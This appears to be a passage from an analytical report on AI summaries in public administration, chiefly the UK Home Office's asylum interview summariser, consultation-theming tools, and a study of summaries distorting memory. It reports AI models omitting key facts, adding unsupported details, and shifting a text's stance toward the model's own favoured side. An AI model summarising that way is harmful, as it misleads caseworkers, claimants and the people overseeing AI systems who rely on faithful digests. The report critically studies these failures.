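The experiment doesn't show how much seeing the other answers caused the changes, because nobody relabelled the comments without seeing those answers. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so they might have changed some labels anyway. They were also limited to one or two words, while the person could write a phrase, which may explain some of the person's new ideas. The study is better evidence that comparing readings can help a reviewer than that people notice things models can't.

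### Agreement between models that share a bias

The most practical use of a rival-model test is to decide which comments a person should read. With the rubric, the models gave three or more themes or differed on stance for 266 of the 1,260 comments, about a fifth. A small team could read all of those. The Department for Transport's tool instead assigns a theme only if a majority of several model readings agree. This rule improved the tool's accuracy, but it can also discard an unusual request that only one reading identified.

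Agreement between models is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each of four models independently misses 10% of delivery conditions, all four will miss the same condition about once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). If they miss conditions for the same reason, such as an awkward phrase, they could all miss the same 10% and still agree perfectly.

Political leanings could have the same effect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when a model's rewrite of a person's post reversed the post's stance, the new stance tended to be the one the model favoured. Two models that favour the same side could therefore reverse the same comment, and a tester who compared only their outputs would count their agreement as a consensus.

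Comparing each output with its source can expose a bias that several models share. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tested several browsers' built-in summaries of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The summaries were broadly accurate but less politically biased and less negative than the articles. News readers may welcome that, but if a council used several models to summarize residents' objections and they all toned the objections down, the summaries would agree with one another and misrepresent the residents.

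A person should therefore also read a random sample of the comments on which the models agree. With the rubric, the models agreed on 377 comments in the US consultation. If the person checked 60 of these and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 5%, or roughly 19 comments that all four models had misread in the same way.

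## Summaries that officials rely on

Officials who use AI summaries usually say the safeguard is that a person makes the final decision. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, says this about asylum claims, where a model summarises a claimant's interview and a caseworker reads the summary when deciding whether the claimant can stay in the country. Each summary covers one person, so claimants don't compete for space, but leaving out a single fact could do far more harm than it would in a consultation about a street.

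An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to extract the main information from the transcript and write a short document. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is instructed to keep a claimant's hedges, for example, or to point out contradictions. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about official guidance on conditions in other countries.

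### A pilot with the worst summaries removed

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of the summariser in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes without the tool (23 ÷ 0.32) and 49 with it. The saving doesn't account for the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before a caseworker could use it.

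The specialists removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot's other findings are therefore based on screened summaries, but the tool now works without that screening.

Of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries and only 11 (42%) thought they contained the right amount of information. These percentages are imprecise because the sample was so small. A survey after the second trial got six replies, and the Home Office left it out of the analysis.

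To see whether the tool affected decisions, reviewers checked a sample from each group. A similar share passed in both, and none of the recorded reasons for failure concerned the tool. The evaluation does not give the size of the samples, but they were probably too small to detect anything short of a large effect. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspectorate calculated that 54% of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. If the true pass rate in the pilot was similar, and reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been:

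1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/334 + 1/95)) = 0.11

A fall of ten percentage points in the quality of decisions could therefore have been mistaken for chance variation. The records were also unreliable. For the same year, the Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Both came from Calibre, the quality assurance system that the pilot also used. A reviewer who found that a caseworker had overlooked a fact might well have recorded this as the caseworker's mistake, without knowing that the summary had left the fact out.

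### What counts as a failed summary

The tool became available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and specialists no longer screen every summary. They checked 203 between April and July. Illingworth, who read some of the disclosures and ministers' answers behind the Open Rights Group's investigation, gives these results:

| Result of first check | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 139 | 68% |
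| Failed | 45 | 22% |
| Unexplained | 19 | 9% |

The 22% failure rate has a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 28% if the sample was random, but it is unclear how the specialists chose the summaries. The rate would be 32% if the 19 unexplained cases were also failures. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review. Of the 56 that reached it, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original 203.

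According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), the campaigners consider both 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The specialists applied different tests, so these figures don't establish that the summaries got worse, though they may well have.

In the pilot, a summary failed if it was inaccurate or left out information. Under the current rule, which Illingworth quotes from a Home Office disclosure in September, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. Relevance, one of five criteria on the marking form, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a summary can't fail on a low relevance score alone.

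Suppose a claimant says that soldiers came to her house, and later adds that they asked for her by name. If the summary mentions the visit and leaves out that detail, everything in it is true, but the caseworker would miss a sign that the soldiers were looking for her in particular. A specialist might fail the summary as useless, or might pass it because it still outlines the case. The Home Office could publish the relevance scores of the summaries that passed, which would show how often they had omissions like this.

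If the current rule passes summaries with omissions that would have failed them in the pilot, the real deterioration is greater than the campaigners' comparison suggests. It could also be smaller, because a complete and accurate summary can now fail for being unhelpful.

### The government's answer

In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Norris, then the responsible minister, stated that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Regular quality checks assess whether caseworkers considered every document. In October, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the AI tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation". According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the spokesperson also said that the department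 monitors the tools and has promised to publish updated evaluations.

In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tool's output against the original. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because a caseworker can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary, and the quality check on documents doesn't test whether the summary was right.

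The duty to read everything is harder to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth argues that caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. That goes a little too far, because people who already know the outline of a story can read 50 pages about it faster without skipping any. The evaluation reports how long caseworkers took but not how much they read, so it can't show which explanation is right.

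Caseworkers have reasons to skim. In the inspectorate's survey of decision makers in the summer of 2025, 84% of the 252 respondents said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Some 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The survey took place before the summariser's rollout, and only six respondents had used it.

No outside body has yet inspected the summariser. The inspectorate has asked the Open Rights Group for more information as it plans next year's work, but won't confirm what it will examine. It also pointed WIRED to its earlier finding that the effectiveness and reliability of a different tool, the policy search tool, "were varied". The same inspection found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. The department's checks on its approved tools would not cover such use.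 Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these cases.

### Whether a caseworker would notice

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. The Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in that time. If each had a summary, and 15% were as bad as those that failed twice in the sample, there would have been more than 10,000 bad summaries. Caseworkers may have noticed many of them without reporting them, so the inbox doesn't measure how many errors people detect. Either way, the Home Office can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the summaries are sound.

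Sim, Eiger and Kohno's *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a caseworker who remembers an interview is well placed to spot an error in its summary. The researchers first tested how well ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised two animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Each model summarised each clip five times, with instructions to be factual and write at least 300 words (SmarterArticles, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*, 2026). Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention the collision. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the event's central details, and 60% of them added something that wasn't in the clip.

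This is weak evidence about interview summaries. The models had to interpret almost identical video clips, each about 25 seconds long, and may not have recognised the collision at all, whereas a model that reads a transcript has the claimant's account in words.

The second experiment matters more for human review. Participants watched one of the clips, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign (a "give way" sign in Britain). Between 24 and 48 hours later they read a summary, which for some of them named the wrong sign, and then took a memory test with two options per question. The analysis covered 328 people:

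| Summary | Identified the right sign |
|---|---|
| Matched the clip | 83.6% |
| Named the wrong sign | 44.8% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, the 39-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 48 points. That is a very large effect for one wrong detail. SmarterArticles calls 44.8% worse than a coin toss, but the interval for that figure would be about 37% to 52%, so the group may have done no worse than guessing. The accurate summary may also have widened the gap by refreshing the other group's memory.

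The researchers planted the error by editing summaries that models had written, so the experiment shows what happens when a summary contains a plausible mistake, but not how often real summaries mislead people. The error was an incorrect detail, and an omission might affect memory differently.

When asked whether it was day or night in the clip, 96.6% of participants answered correctly, so they had not simply forgotten it. According to a Taiwanese news report, SUN MEDIA's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), participants who were warned that AI had produced the summary were affected as much as the others, however much they trusted AI. A label such as "AI-generated, check before use" may therefore give little protection unless the reader checks.

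Like the participants, many caseworkers are probably reading a summary of a conversation they took part in. Those in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and 73% of decision makers in the inspectorate's survey said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim. SmarterArticles also describes a 1978 experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns, in which misleading information had more effect just before a memory test than straight after the event. A caseworker may read the summary just before making a decision, when errors in it could do the most damage.

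Unlike the participants, though, a caseworker can open the transcript. As a simple precaution, the caseworker could note the main points of the claim from the transcript before opening the summary, then compare the notes with the summary. A missing fact would stand out, and the notes would be a record that the summary could not have influenced. Nobody appears to have tested this with asylum cases, and it would take up some of the 23 minutes.

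### What agreement with human analysts leaves out

Evaluators of government consultation tools mainly ask whether the tool assigns the same themes to a response as human analysts do. This comparison suits a task on which people disagree. When the UK government's Incubator for AI evaluated its tool Consult, pairs of human reviewers chose identical sets of themes for only 65% of responses, so nobody should expect a model to match one reviewer every time. The Department for Transport's tool improved its accuracy by taking several readings from a model and keeping the themes that appeared in most of them. Canada's government set a target of 90% correct categorisation for its AI consultation.

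A tool can meet an overall target, such as Canada's 90% correct categorisation, and still lose a rare request. Suppose 1,000 residents answer a consultation on a street closure, each raising one theme, and 20 of them ask for early deliveries. If the tool files those 20 under "traffic" and gets the other 980 right, it agrees with the human analysts 98% of the time, but its list of themes doesn't show that anyone asked for early deliveries. An evaluator should report agreement for each theme, along with how many people raised it.

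Even perfect agreement on themes would show little about people's stances. A resident who would accept the closure if early deliveries were allowed and one who rejects it because of deliveries could both be counted under "deliveries". Officials who see only the number of responses under each theme can't tell these residents apart.

The themes are also only an intermediate step, because officials usually read a report based on them. The person or other model that writes the report can still drop a condition or add a recommendation. To test the report, human analysts would have to compare it with a sample of the original responses.

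People whose labels are used to evaluate a tool should label the responses before they see the tool's labels. Otherwise they may borrow from them, as the person who reviewed comments on US food benefits may have done. If people only approve or edit the tool's suggestions, agreement could be high because the tool influenced them.

Staff who oversee AI systems may also rely on summaries, such as digests of user complaints or of public comments on how a model should behave. Very little evidence has been published on how faithful these are. The closest measurement is probably the test in which Anthropic's Clio sorted synthetic conversations by topic. A good score on that test doesn't establish whether someone reading a digest of real complaints would learn what users objected to, or how strongly. Because Clio discards very small groups, a serious complaint from a few people could disappear before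 anyone responsible for the model saw it.

### Links, originals and corrections

If officials are going to rely on summaries, there are three common ways to make errors easier to find. A summary can link each statement to the passage behind it, the reader can have access to the full original, and the people whose words it summarises can have a right to correct it. They catch different faults:

| Fault | Links to passages | Access to the original | Right of correction |
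|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Yes, if the reader opens the link | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Omission | No | Yes, if the reader reads everything | Yes, for the person's own points |
| Stance drift | Often | Yes, with careful comparison | Yes |
| Misattribution | Yes, if the passage names the speaker | Yes | Yes, if either person notices |
| Unequal space for different groups | No | Only by reading all the contributions | Rarely |

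The pilot version of the asylum summariser had no links to the interview record. Its designers left them out to keep the software simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the government's description of the tool as an aid to navigating the record.

Links would make additions much easier to catch, because an invented statement would either have no link or link to a passage that doesn't support it. They would not help the claimant whom the soldiers asked for by name. The summary's sentence about the visit would link to her answer about the visit, which supports it, but the summary omits her later answer, so no link would lead to it. The software could partly fix this by also highlighting the unlinked passages of the transcript so that the caseworker could read those first.

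Links from a summary to the evidence help only if caseworkers open them. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links that followed. Caseworkers have a duty to read the evidence, so they may behave differently from people browsing the web. The Home Office could find out by recording how often caseworkers open the links, and by planting a few errors in summaries of old cases to see how many they catch.

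Someone with access to the original transcript can find almost any fault in a summary of one interview, but only by reading it. The transcript may also be incomplete. In the case files they examined, the borders inspectors found that interviewers had asked some claimants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. A summary of such an interview could match the transcript perfectly and still leave out the claimant's main reason for fleeing, and only the claimant would know it was missing.

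Claimants currently can't see the summary, and ministers have confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it used AI. According to a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data could breach UK data protection law. A right to correct the summaries would be of little use unless claimants were told about them, because people are unlikely to ask for a document they don't know exists.

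Letting claimants correct the summary also has drawbacks. Many would need it in another language, and some would need a lawyer to explain which omissions matter. Some might use the opportunity to change their account, so the Home Office would have to keep both the original and corrected summaries.

For asylum claims, the simplest arrangement would be to send claimants the summary with the interview record, which they already have a right to correct, before the caseworker reads either. That would delay some decisions, but claimants know what happened and have the strongest reason to check the summary closely.
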